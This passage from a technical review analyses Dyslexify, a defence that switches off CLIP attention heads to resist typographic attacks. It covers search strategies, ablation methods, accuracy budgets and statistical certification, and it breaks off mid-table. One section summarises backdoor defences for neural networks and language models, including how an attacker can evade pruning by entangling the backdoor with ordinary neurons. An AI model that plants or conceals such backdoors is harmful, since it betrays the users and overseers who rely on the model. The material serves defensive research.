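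Extra tests are worthwhile only if they lead to a better set, and there is some evidence that the type of search matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) pruned neurons from small networks trained on modular arithmetic and counted how many were left just before test accuracy fell below a threshold. It compared a full greedy search with a single pass in order of outgoing weight size. One change to the training rule made the remaining circuit 2.4 times as large under the greedy search, but 12 times as large under the single pass. This suggests that a fixed order can distort how many components a behaviour seems to need.

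### Updating the ranking during the search

A cheaper improvement would be to keep the single pass but recalculate the ranking along the way. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, argue that fixed rankings go stale, because removing one head changes how the others behave. Their method makes language models smaller by removing the least important heads. It scores each head by the product of three numbers:

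score = ‖G_Q‖ × ‖G_K‖ × ‖G_V‖

Each G measures how sensitive the model's output is to one of the head's weight matrices. The matrices Q and K determine where the head attends, and V determines what it extracts. The method removes the head with the lowest score, then recalculates all the scores. It can stop at a set number of heads or when accuracy falls too far.

Guo and Sheridan found that removing a single head changed the gradients in other layers as well as its own, which supports their argument. The language model BERT classified the sentiment of financial texts with 96.8% accuracy before pruning and 90.1% with about a fifth of its heads left. The method did better than a fixed ranking based on how widely each head spreads its attention. But that ranking uses a different score, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of updating the score from the benefit of using a better one.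 A fairer test would compare the method with a ranking that calculates the gradient score once and keeps it fixed.

Dyslexify's scores can also become outdated, because ablating a head changes the cls token's state and therefore the attention of heads in later layers.

Recalculating the scores would take little time because it requires only 10,000 images, whereas testing one head on the full ImageNet-100 training set requires about 200,000, half clean and half attacked. Updating the ranking after each of the 29 additions in ViT-L would therefore use fewer images than testing two more heads. It is an open question whether updating the ranking would produce a better set.

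### Choosing heads with a threshold

The simplest alternative to the search is to ablate every head whose score exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues did this in July 2026 with their Text Attribution Score. They selected heads that scored more than z standard deviations above their layer's average, with z = 1 as the default. They tested three values of z on ViT-H/14, using attacked images from RTA-100 and clean images from ImageNet-100.

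| Threshold z | Heads selected | Attacked accuracy | Answers naming the written word | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unmodified model | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1.0 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Ablating four heads gave more than half of the improvement, and ablating fifteen gave the best result. Ablating the next nine reduced the share of answers that named the written word by another 1.4 points, but it did not increase the share that named the object. Other wrong answers rose from 8.3% to 10.1%. The difference in attacked accuracy between fifteen and 24 heads is only about four of the 1,000 images in RTA-100, so it may be due to chance. Even so, ablating the extra heads brought no visible benefit, and Dyslexify's skip rule is designed to leave such heads out.

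A threshold also places no limit on the loss of clean accuracy. All three settings stayed within one point of the original model, but the method did not ensure this. A user could enforce a budget by trying several thresholds and keeping the most robust model that fits, which would take a handful of evaluations instead of hundreds. This still could not drop one harmful head from the middle of the ranking, because each threshold takes all the heads above it.

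The sweep does not show that a threshold works as well as a search with the same ranking, because Liu and colleagues also used a different score from Dyslexify, considered different layers and suppressed heads differently.

Results from another kind of pruning suggest that removing everything at once becomes risky when the final circuit is very small. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) removed connections between a network's components and retrained the network between cuts. For circuits with sixteen connections or fewer, accuracy was 0.965 with gradual removal, 0.450 with removal in five stages, and 0.026 with a single cut. When more than 200 connections remained, five stages worked about as well as gradual removal.

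The network can adapt after each cut there, which gives gradual removal an advantage it lacks in Dyslexify. Dyslexify also leaves around 90% or more of the heads in place, so the failures in very small circuits may have little bearing on it.

### Running time

Hufe and colleagues compared the computing resources used by their search and by Defense-Prefix, a defence that trains an additional token for CLIP's text encoder. Both methods used the whole ImageNet-100 training set and ran on one Nvidia H200 GPU.

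| Model | Dyslexify | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 3,818 seconds | 14,598 seconds |
| ViT-L | 23,518 seconds | 23,145 seconds |
| ViT-H | 24,237 seconds | 39,483 seconds |

Dyslexify took about an hour on ViT-B, roughly a quarter of the time Defense-Prefix took. On ViT-L, both methods took around six and a half hours. The search took nearly as long on ViT-L as on the larger ViT-H, probably because it tested more heads there. It selected 29 heads in ViT-L and 24 in ViT-H.

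These times make a full greedy search unattractive at this scale. If the single pass on ViT-L tested all 288 listed heads, each test took about 82 seconds, and the 7,946 tests in a full search would take about seven and a half days. If the pass ended early, each test took longer, and the full search would too.

The search needs much less memory than training because it runs the model forwards without computing gradients. Hufe and colleagues used a graphics card with 24 GB of memory to run it on all five encoders, including those with more than a billion parameters. Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than ViT-L.

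The simplest way to speed up the search is to use fewer images. Hufe and colleagues report that the search selects nearly the same heads and gives similar robustness with a much smaller random subset of ImageNet-100. Liu and colleagues got more mixed results when they reran Dyslexify with 0.1% of ImageNet's training images, or about 1,280. Average accuracy under attack on RTA-100 across the five models was 67.0%, slightly below the 68.5% that Hufe and colleagues reported.

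Individual models differed much more on Disentangling, a collection of fewer than 200 photographs with misleading sticky notes. ViT-H fell from 72.2% in the original to 53.9% in the rerun, while ViT-L rose from 60.6% to 68.9%. These gaps suggest that the search selected noticeably different heads. The two groups may also have prepared the attacked images differently, so the small number of images may not be the only reason.

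Choosing heads with a threshold is even faster. Liu and colleagues needed 24 seconds to score the heads of ViT-H/14 on an A100, an older processor than the H200. That is about a thousandth of the time Dyslexify took on ViT-H, partly because they used far fewer images and tested no ablated models to choose the heads. A few hours of search matters little to a defender who modifies one model and then uses it for months. The difference matters more when comparing many models, scores or budgets.

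### Earlier pruning methods

Researchers removed components in a fixed order while monitoring accuracy well before Dyslexify. Hufe and colleagues cite neither of the two closest precedents, so these may not have directly influenced their method.

The first is a defence against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a malicious trainer builds into a network. The network works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses in a face-recognition system. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from the observation that triggers often activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Its pruning defence runs the network on clean images, records each neuron's average activation and removes neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy on clean validation data falls below a set limit.

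Pruning has roughly three phases. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, so removing them changes nothing. The next respond only to the trigger, and the attack begins to fail. The last are neurons needed to process clean inputs, so accuracy drops and the pruning stops. With the loss of accuracy limited to four percentage points, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech recognition and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

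The accuracy limit serves a different purpose here than in Dyslexify. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attacked accuracy, so clean accuracy is the only signal for when to stop. The neurons that matter least for clean inputs are removed first, so once accuracy starts to fall, removing more neurons is likely to lower it further. Dyslexify ranks heads by their attention to text, which is a poor guide to how much removing them will lower clean accuracy. A large drop from one head is therefore a weaker reason to stop, as D and E showed in the example.

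Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also found that an attacker who anticipates their pruning defence can defeat it by training the network so that the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs. They responded by briefly retraining the pruned network on clean data, and called the combination fine-pruning. In some cases it reduced the attack's success rate to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. No one planted CLIP's typographic weakness, but the same difficulty would arise if the heads that process text were also essential for processing ordinary images.

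Pruning to an accuracy limit does not always work. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that no level of Fine-Pruning gave an acceptable compromise on networks that locate objects in images. For three of the networks, the attack's success rate fell below 50% only after pruning removed more than 50%, 60% or 70% of the neurons, and by then the detectors had largely stopped working. Against one type of attack, pruning made matters worse. An accuracy budget would have prevented the collapse but left the backdoor in place.

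The other precedent, on attention heads, is *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who studied how many heads a trained language model needs. They removed heads one at a time from the encoder of a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Michel and colleagues with introducing the practice of testing a head by setting its output to zero.

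To remove many heads without searching through every combination, Michel and colleagues sorted them once by estimated importance:

importance of head h = average of |∂L / ∂ξₕ|

Here L is the model's loss on an example, and ξₕ is a switch that equals 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. The derivative estimates how much the loss would change if the switch changed slightly. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling.

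They removed the least important heads first, a tenth of the total at a time, and recorded how performance changed. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before there was a noticeable effect. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply. They also tried ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This took longer and gave worse results, which suggests that the effects of removing single heads may not be the best guide to the effect of removing many at once.

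Michel and colleagues looked for heads that a model could do without, whereas Dyslexify identifies heads that cause a particular problem. PURE, a later backdoor defence proposed by Zhao, Xu and Yuan in 2024, combines the two aims by removing attention heads that a backdoor may have compromised, subject to an accuracy threshold. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses PURE as a baseline with the threshold at 85%, alongside the neuron-pruning defence from 2018, which stops after accuracy drops by more than 4%. The 85% threshold is a fixed level of accuracy, unlike Dyslexify's budget.

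*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the trade-off in choosing an accuracy threshold. A high threshold protects accuracy but may leave the backdoor active, while a low one allows more pruning and more damage. In one test, on a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, the model's answer changed on 41.7% of triggered inputs after ordinary fine-tuning. The best pruning method, which used reinforcement learning to decide what to remove, reduced this to 28.1%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.8%, so a model can have its full accuracy budget left and still be vulnerable.

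An accuracy limit can also be part of the training objective. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, wanted to stop language models from reproducing passages of their training data word for word. They gave each head a gate that could be open or closed, kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to minimise

max(0, L_gated − L_original − log r) + λ Σ σ(α)

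The first term is zero as long as the ratio of the gated model's perplexity to the original model's is no higher than r. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Here r is 1, which allows no increase in perplexity. In the second term, σ(α) is close to 1 for an open gate and close to 0 for a closed one, so this term favours closing gates, and λ sets how strongly. Gates can close and reopen during training, so the method can revise its earlier choices, which Dyslexify cannot do.

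In GPT-2-XL, this procedure removed 729 of the 1,200 heads. The number of memorised passages that the model reproduced after a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315, and perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 729 random heads instead, the model reproduced only 140 passages, but this was because it had become too poor at predicting text to reproduce much, with perplexity rising to 146.82.

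The gates were trained without any measure of memorisation. They removed every head the model could do without, and memorisation fell as a side effect. This removed 61% of the heads, whereas Dyslexify, which also requires each removal to improve robustness, removed at most about 10%. The improvement in perplexity applies only to the benchmark used to train the gates, although Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured it on separate text. Removing so many heads could easily harm abilities that this benchmark does not test.

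## What switching heads off costs on clean inputs

How quickly the search uses up its accuracy budget depends partly on what replaces a head's output. The measured drop in clean accuracy has a margin of error and reflects only the abilities that the clean images test.

### What replaces a head's output

Dyslexify zeroes only a head's output to the cls token. Later heads can still use its output to the patches, which limits the damage to ordinary image processing. But information about the written word also stays in the patches, and Hufe and colleagues list this as a limitation. Many systems that combine an image encoder with a language model pass the patch vectors to the language model, so the word can still influence the answer.

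For such systems, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' outputs to zero at every position. This is a larger intervention, because every later head reads from the patches. Accuracy still barely changed on 3,166 multiple-choice questions about images without an attack. Gemma-3 12B answered 2,996 correctly instead of 3,000, InternVL3.5 8B 3,017 instead of 3,019, and Qwen3-VL 8B 3,011 instead of 3,010.

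Zero is only one possible replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare it with several others, which would work as follows for an image encoder:

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | What the replacement keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | nothing |
| Mean | the head's average output over many images | the part that is the same for every image |
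| Resample | the head's output on another image, chosen at random | a realistic output, but for the wrong image |
| Counterfactual | the head's output on the same image without the word | everything except the effect of the word |
| Optimal | the constant that harms the model's predictions least | no information about the image |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

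Setting a head's output to zero can cause a lot of spoofing. Suppose that one number in the output always lies between 4 and 6, and that later layers use its exact value. Replacing it with 5 deletes the information but stays within the normal range. Replacing it with 0 also shifts the cls token's state by about 5, which may make the later layers behave unpredictably. If the search ablates several heads, these shifts can accumulate.

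Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the output with the constant a* that minimises

average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the original model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the head's output fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with up to 1,000 training steps per component. It stops early if the loss on separate data has not improved for 150 steps.

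Li and Janson tested the replacements on GPT-2-small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four methods remove everything the component reveals about the input, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing caused almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

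If the same were true of CLIP, Dyslexify would use up much of its accuracy budget on avoidable damage and might stop before reaching useful heads. The evidence suggests the problem is smaller in CLIP. Zeroing eight heads in ViT-B raised its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images by 0.64 points, and the other four models lost between 0.24 and 0.66 points. Mean ablation would still be worth trying because it needs only one pass over a set of clean images to compute the averages. Afterwards, the model adds a fixed vector to the cls token in place of each ablated head's output.

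Resampling and counterfactual ablation are useful for studying a model but not for defending one. Resampling would add information about an unrelated picture. Counterfactual ablation needs a copy of the image without the word, and anyone who had that copy could classify it instead. Hufe and colleagues tested an approximation of such a copy, made by using a text detector to find writing and then blurring it, and clean accuracy changed by at most 0.28 points in any of the five models. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas ablation adds no computation once the search is over.

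### Moving a head's attention to the cls token

Attention reweighting reduces what a head takes from the patches without deleting its whole output. It sets the cls token's attention to itself to a chosen value α between 0 and 1, then rescales the attention to the patches so that the weights still add up to 1:

new weight on the cls token = α

new weight on patch j = aⱼ × (1 − α) / Σₖ aₖ

The sum covers all the patches. Head A from the earlier example gave 0.20 of its attention to the cls token, 0.10 to patches without text and 0.70 to patches with text. Setting α to 0.6 halves all the patch weights, so the text patches get 0.35, and setting α to 1 reduces all the patch weights to zero. The head's Typographic Attention Score stays at 0.875 for every α below 1, because reweighting does not change how the head divides its attention among the patches.

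Even at α = 1, the head still writes its learned transformation of the cls token's current state to the cls token. That state already contains information about the image, and may contain information about the word if earlier heads have put it there. Reweighting therefore ablates the head less completely than zeroing does.

Reweighting a head may also disturb the model less than zeroing it. The head that Dyslexify ranks first in ViT-B attends more to the cls token when an image contains no text. A high α therefore puts this head in a state that is common on ordinary images, whereas an output of exactly zero may never occur. The published results do not show which method disturbs the model less, because Hufe and colleagues measured clean accuracy after zeroing and Liu and colleagues measured it after reweighting, on different sets of heads.

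Hufe and colleagues used reweighting to test whether the heads they had selected really cause typographic attacks to succeed. They set α to eleven values from 0 to 1 in all the selected heads and ran the model on the attacked version of ImageNet-100. For each value, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the object and to the written word. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. (The caption of their figure describes the opposite direction, which contradicts both the formula and the main text.)

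This is stronger evidence than a high attention score, since scaling the heads' attention to the patches changed the model's answer. It does not show that the heads carry only information about text, because α scales attention to all patches, including those that show the object.

Liu and colleagues tried five values of α on heads they had selected with their own scores and averaged the results over five CLIP models. As α increased, the models named the object more often and the written word less often, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. This suggests that these heads are not important for recognising objects, since otherwise clean accuracy should have fallen as α approached 1. They therefore use α = 1 in their defence.

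### Muting heads only when their output is unusually large

Most images contain no attack, so muting the same heads on every image gives up some accuracy for no benefit. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a gate that mutes a selected head only when its output is unusually large. For each image x, the gate measures the length of the vector that the head would add to the cls token:

φ(x) = ‖ Σⱼ aⱼ W xⱼ ‖

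The defender first runs the model on clean images, which need no labels, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ for each head. When the model is in use, the gate moves all the head's attention to the cls token if

(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ

and leaves the head alone otherwise. The model computes nearly everything needed for φ anyway, so the gate adds very little work. Liu and colleagues tried seven values of θ for each model, from 0.25 to 3, and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on a set of attacked images.

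The gate preserved the most clean accuracy where constant muting had lowered it most. When Liu and colleagues selected heads in ViT-bigG/14 with the Clarity Score, constant muting lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, well over Dyslexify's budget, but only by 0.4 points with the gate. Averaged over the five models, the gate cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.2 points for heads selected with the Clarity Score, but only from 0.4 to 0.3 for those selected with the Text Attribution Score. The gate also reduced the gain in accuracy under attack on most of the test collections.

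Liu and colleagues say that accuracy on clean images drops little because those images rarely trigger the gate. This is plausible for the Clarity Score heads in ViT-bigG/14, where they set θ to 1.5. If φ followed a normal distribution, about 7% of clean images would exceed that threshold. But they set θ to 0.25 in four of their ten combinations of model and score, and about 40% of clean images would exceed that. In those cases, the drop must be small mainly because muting the heads does little harm.

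### How precisely a set of images measures the loss

A budget of one percentage point is small compared with the error in many accuracy measurements. The search compares two versions of a model on the same images, so the error depends on how many answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If q is the share of answers that change in either direction and d is the net fall in accuracy, the standard error with n images is

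√((q − d²) / n)

Suppose that 2% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. Then q is 3%, d is one point, and the errors are as follows:

| Clean images | Standard error | 95% range for a measured fall of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | about 0.5 points | 0.1 to 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | about 0.25 points | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | about 0.05 points | 0.9 to 1.1 points |

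Testing both versions on the same images makes the estimated difference in accuracy much more precise. If each version ran on its own random sample of 5,000 images, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 0.9 points at an accuracy of about 75%.

Hufe and colleagues ran their search on the ImageNet-100 training set, which is about the size of the largest sample in the table, so chance had little influence on when the search stopped. Liu and colleagues used the smallest sample when they reran Dyslexify in July. With so few images, a search that stops after losing one point of accuracy could easily stop several heads too early or too late.

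Published estimates of the accuracy lost on clean inputs have similar margins of error. For the Clarity Score heads in ViT-B/16, Liu and colleagues measured a fall of 0.4 points under constant muting, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.2, so we can't tell from this measurement whether muting these heads does any harm. For ViT-bigG/14, they measured a fall of 3.3 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.0, so muting clearly reduces accuracy in that model.

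Testing many head sets on the same images also introduces a bias, because the search accepts only sets whose measured loss is within the budget, and some will pass by luck. With 1,280 images and 3% of answers changing, a head set that truly lowers accuracy by 1.5 points has about a 15% chance of appearing to lower it by less than one point. If a user tested ten such sets on separate samples, the chance that at least one would pass is about 80%. Using the same images for all the sets reduces this risk, because their errors are then similar, but does not eliminate it.

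Dyslexify limits this problem by ending the search at the first useful head whose removal exceeds the accuracy budget. The problem returns if a user repeats the search with other rankings or settings and keeps the best result.

### Certifying that a head set is within the budget

The simplest remedy is to choose the heads using one set of images and measure the final accuracy loss on another. The second measurement has no selection bias as long as the user makes it only once. But if removing the chosen heads exceeds the accuracy budget, the user will want to try removing fewer, and testing several choices on the second set of images reintroduces the bias.

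*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by treating each candidate setting as a statistical hypothesis. For head ablation, the hypothesis would be that switching off a given set of heads lowers accuracy by more than the budget ε. The user calculates a p-value, the probability of measuring a loss at least as low as the one observed if the true loss were only just over the budget. A small p-value is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and certifying the set as within budget. The method then corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of certifying any set that is over the budget is at most δ, for example 10%.

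One way to correct for testing many sets is to divide δ by the number of sets, but this makes each test much stricter. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The user fixes an order in advance, tests each set at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. To certify any bad set, the procedure must pass the first bad set in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Any further mistakes can happen only after that one, so they do not raise the overall chance of error.

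This suits Dyslexify well because the search produces an ordered sequence of head sets. In ViT-B, the first set contains one head, and each later set adds another, up to eight. After the search, the user could test these eight sets in order on new images and deploy the largest one that passes. A set within the budget may fail by chance, in which case the user gets a smaller set than the budget allows, but the guarantee still holds.

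To be certified, a set of heads must have a measured accuracy loss somewhat below the budget. If δ is 10% and 3% of answers change, a normal approximation puts the limit at about 0.4 points with 1,280 images, 0.7 with 5,000 and 0.93 with 100,000. Dividing δ among the eight sets would lower the limit for 5,000 images from 0.7 to about 0.45. The largest ImageNet-100 loss that Hufe and colleagues report is 0.66 points, for ViT-g. With 5,000 images and δ undivided, that loss would just pass if 3% of answers changed and fail if 4.5% did.

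The normal approximation does not give an exact guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give p-values that are valid for any sample size, but these require a loss between 0 and 1. The change in accuracy on a single image can be −1, when ablation corrects a wrong answer. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) counts such cases as 0, but it prunes models to save computation, where corrections are rare. Ablating heads that respond to text may correct many answers, as the higher clean accuracy of ViT-B suggests. In the example above, 2% of answers became wrong and 1% became right, so counting corrections as 0 would make a net loss of one point look like a loss of two.

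One could instead rescale the change to run from 0 to 1, which keeps the corrections, but the exact test then needs far more data. Even with 100,000 images, it would certify a one-point budget only if the measured loss were below about 0.4 points.

Pareto Testing, a method from Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues, combines certification with a search. It uses half of the data to find settings that no other setting beats on every objective, and orders them by how likely they are to pass. It then uses fixed-sequence testing to check them on the other half. They used it on BERT to choose among 6,480 combinations of how many attention heads to prune, how many words to drop and how many layers to skip. When they selected a combination without correcting for multiple tests, the true loss of accuracy exceeded the limit more often than the 10% they had allowed. With the correction, the loss exceeded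 the limit no more than 10% of the time.

For Dyslexify, the user would control clean loss and maximise attacked accuracy. Ordinary p-values require a sample size fixed in advance, so a user who wants to add images until the result is clear would need a further refinement. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes versions based on e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the user checks it.

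All these guarantees assume that the images the model sees in use resemble the test images. They also apply only to average accuracy, so a certified model may still do much worse on one class. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues show how to set a separate limit for every class, but this takes a lot of data. An ImageNet-100 validation set of 5,000 images has only 50 per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points.

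### Losses outside the benchmark

ViT-L is the clearest example of why relying on one benchmark is risky. Ablating 29 heads lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-100 by only 0.24 points, about a quarter of the budget, but accuracy fell further on two narrower collections. On Aircraft, which has 100 types of aeroplane, it fell by 1.74 points, from 36.36% to 34.62%. On Food-101, which has 101 kinds of dish, it fell by 1.17 points, from 90.48% to 89.31%, which means about 12% more mistakes. Hufe and colleagues describe ViT-L as the only one of the five models to lose more than about a point on these collections.

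The paper does not explain the accuracy losses. Aeroplanes often carry an airline's name or other markings, and some food photographs show packaging or menus, so text may have been helping the model. The ablated heads may also process fine details that have nothing to do with text. Comparing the losses on images with and without visible writing would help distinguish these explanations.

Training a defence on a single benchmark can make its losses even harder to see. Defense-Prefix raised ViT-L's accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images by 1.94 points but lowered accuracy on Aircraft by 3.42 points, about twice the loss from Dyslexify. A user who checked only ImageNet-100 would have concluded that Defense-Prefix improves clean accuracy. Hufe and colleagues suggest that training on attacked ImageNet-100 images also taught Defense-Prefix features specific to that benchmark.

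The largest loss is in reading text. Hufe and colleagues tested the models on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped photographs of words, using zero-shot classification with a list of possible words as the labels. Each image has a small list of 50 words and a medium list of 1,000.

| Model | Small list, original | Small list, ablated | Medium list, original | Medium list, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
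| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 11.4% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 35.8% | 15.3% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 45.1% | 29.4% |

The losses range from about 8 to 30 points. ViT-B lost more than half of its accuracy on the small list, even though its accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose. All the models still read words at above chance accuracy (2% on the small list and 0.1% on the medium one), so some information about words must reach the cls token by routes other than the ablated heads.

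A user can protect an ability by setting a separate accuracy budget for it. *Learn then Test* and Pareto Testing both allow several budgets at once, and a head set passes only if it meets all of them. This would work well for Aircraft and Food-101. A tight budget for word recognition would probably leave few heads to ablate, because the attack depends on the same ability.

### When a model can do without reading

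Hufe and colleagues recommend their models for safety-critical uses where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it. Giving up some ability to read text is attractive when the correct answer never depends on text and people who might want to deceive the model can influence what it sees. A system that identifies animals in photographs sent in by the public meets both conditions.

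Many other uses require the model to read text, such as searching scanned documents, recognising road signs and moderating memes, where the caption may be the only offensive part. In medical images, the need varies. The diagnosis of a skin lesion should not depend on writing in the picture, but X-rays often carry a letter "R" to mark the patient's right side. A defender should therefore check what the text in a collection is for before deciding that the model can ignore it.

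A gate that mutes heads only when their output is unusually large may not solve this problem. It leaves the heads alone on most images without text, but it is designed to mute them when text appears, and it cannot tell a misleading label from a useful one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence sacrifices some legitimate reading and leave measuring the loss to future work. Their clean results, like those of Hufe and colleagues on ImageNet-100, mostly show the effect on images where reading was unnecessary.

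However, ablation is easy to reverse because it changes no weights. A system could switch the heads off to classify an object and back on to read a sign. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) instead trains an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. The instruction determines whether the vector represents the object or the text, and telling the encoder to ignore text made it more robust to typographic attacks. This method requires a specially trained encoder, whereas switching heads on and off works with an existing CLIP model. Both approaches require determining whether the text matters before reading it, which a general-purpose assistant may not be able to do.

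## When the effects of heads do not add up

Ablating two heads together can change accuracy by much more, or much less, than the sum of their separate effects. This may lead a search to the wrong heads, depending on the assumptions built into it about how effects combine.

### Three assumptions

The strongest assumption is additivity, which means that ablating several heads together has the sum of their single-head effects. If G(C) = T(C) − T(∅) is the rise in attacked accuracy from ablating the set C, additivity requires

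G(C) = Σ G({h}), summed over the heads h in C

If the effects of heads add up, the best set of k heads is the k heads with the largest single-head effects. A user could measure each head once and ablate the top k together without testing any combinations.

Dyslexify assumes less because its search tests each candidate head together with the heads already ablated, which accounts for interactions among the chosen heads. It requires only that ablating each useful head raises accuracy under attack at least slightly when the search reaches it. This condition fails for groups of heads that improve accuracy only when all of them are ablated.

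The search also relies on the ranking to put useful heads early, which can fail even if all effects add up exactly. Suppose that ablating one head raises attacked accuracy by 0.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9, while ablating another raises attacked accuracy by 20 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2. If the ranking puts the nearly useless head first, the search adds it and then stops, because adding the other head would bring the clean loss to 1.1 points and exceed the budget. Attacked accuracy then rises by only 0.1 points, instead of the 20 it would gain if the heads were ranked in the opposite order.

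### Redundant heads and heads in series

Two invented examples show how the effects of heads can fail to add up in opposite directions. In both, heads P and Q help a written word mislead the model.

| Heads ablated | Attacked accuracy if P and Q are redundant | Attacked accuracy if P and Q work in series |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% |
| P | 50% | 70% |
| Q | 50% | 70% |
| P and Q | 70% | 70% |
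| **Sum of single-head effects** | 0 points | 40 points |
| **Joint effect** | 20 points | 20 points |

In the redundant case, each head carries the written word to the cls token, and either one is enough to mislead the model. Ablating P alone brings no gain, so the search skips it. Ablating Q with P active again brings no gain either, so the search skips Q too. A full greedy search would also fail, because no single head brings a gain when removed alone. Backward elimination would succeed if it started with both heads ablated, since restoring either one would lower attacked accuracy by 20 points. Even a simple score threshold would work if both heads attended strongly to text, because it does not require a gain from ablating either head.

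In the series case, Q attends to the word only after P has written a signal to the cls token, so removing either head breaks the chain. Once the search has ablated P, ablating Q brings no further benefit, so the search leaves Q active. A user who chose heads by their single-head effects would ablate both, and might lose more clean accuracy without reducing the vulnerability any further.

Kadem and Zheng point out that common tests of whether an explanation matches a model's workings assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. This assumption fails in both examples, because the importance of P depends on whether Q is active.

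Clean accuracy can behave in the same way. Two heads may have overlapping roles in recognising objects, so that removing either one lowers accuracy by 0.1 points but removing both lowers it by two points. Dyslexify's search would measure the larger drop when it tested the second head.

The search also has some protection against redundancy, because it accepts any gain above zero. If ablating P alone corrects slightly more answers than it makes wrong, the search adds P and then measures a gain of nearly the full 20 points when it tests Q. This works only if the measurement is precise enough. Suppose ablating P changes 3% of answers, for a true gain of 0.2 points. On 100,000 images, the measured gain would almost certainly be positive. On 1,280 images, it would be zero or negative about a third of the time, and the search would skip P.

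### Accuracy has a threshold

Heads can look redundant even if none of them affects another's output. Accuracy depends on which label scores highest, so removing a head can considerably weaken the written word's influence without changing the answer.

Consider the margin between the score of the correct object and the score of the written word. The model names the object if the margin is positive, assuming that no third label scores higher. Suppose that ablating either P or Q raises the margin by 2, and that ablating both raises it by exactly 4:

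| Heads ablated | Margin on image 1 | Margin on image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 (wrong) | −1.5 (wrong) |
| P | −1.0 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
| Q | −1.0 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
| P and Q | 1.0 (right) | 2.5 (right) |

P and Q have additive effects on the margin, but they appear redundant on image 1 and appear to work in series on image 2. Over a collection of images, the accuracy gained from each further head may grow or shrink, depending on how many images have margins near zero at that point.

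A search could therefore use the average margin instead of attacked accuracy to decide whether removing a head helps. In this example, the margin would show that removing P helps on both images. But the average can also rise because the model becomes more confident about images it already classifies correctly, so a user would still need to check accuracy at the end. The margin would also not reveal true backup heads, which start to carry the word only after another head is removed.

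### A direct test of additivity

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran the most thorough test of whether ablation effects add up, more than a year before Dyslexify. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, they ablated large random groups of components and tried to predict the results with a simple sum, a method they call COAR (component attribution via regression).

Their components were much smaller than attention heads. In two convolutional networks, each component was a filter, which detects one pattern across an image. In a vision transformer, each component was a single row of a weight matrix.

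| Network | Training data | Components | Share ablated each time | Random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
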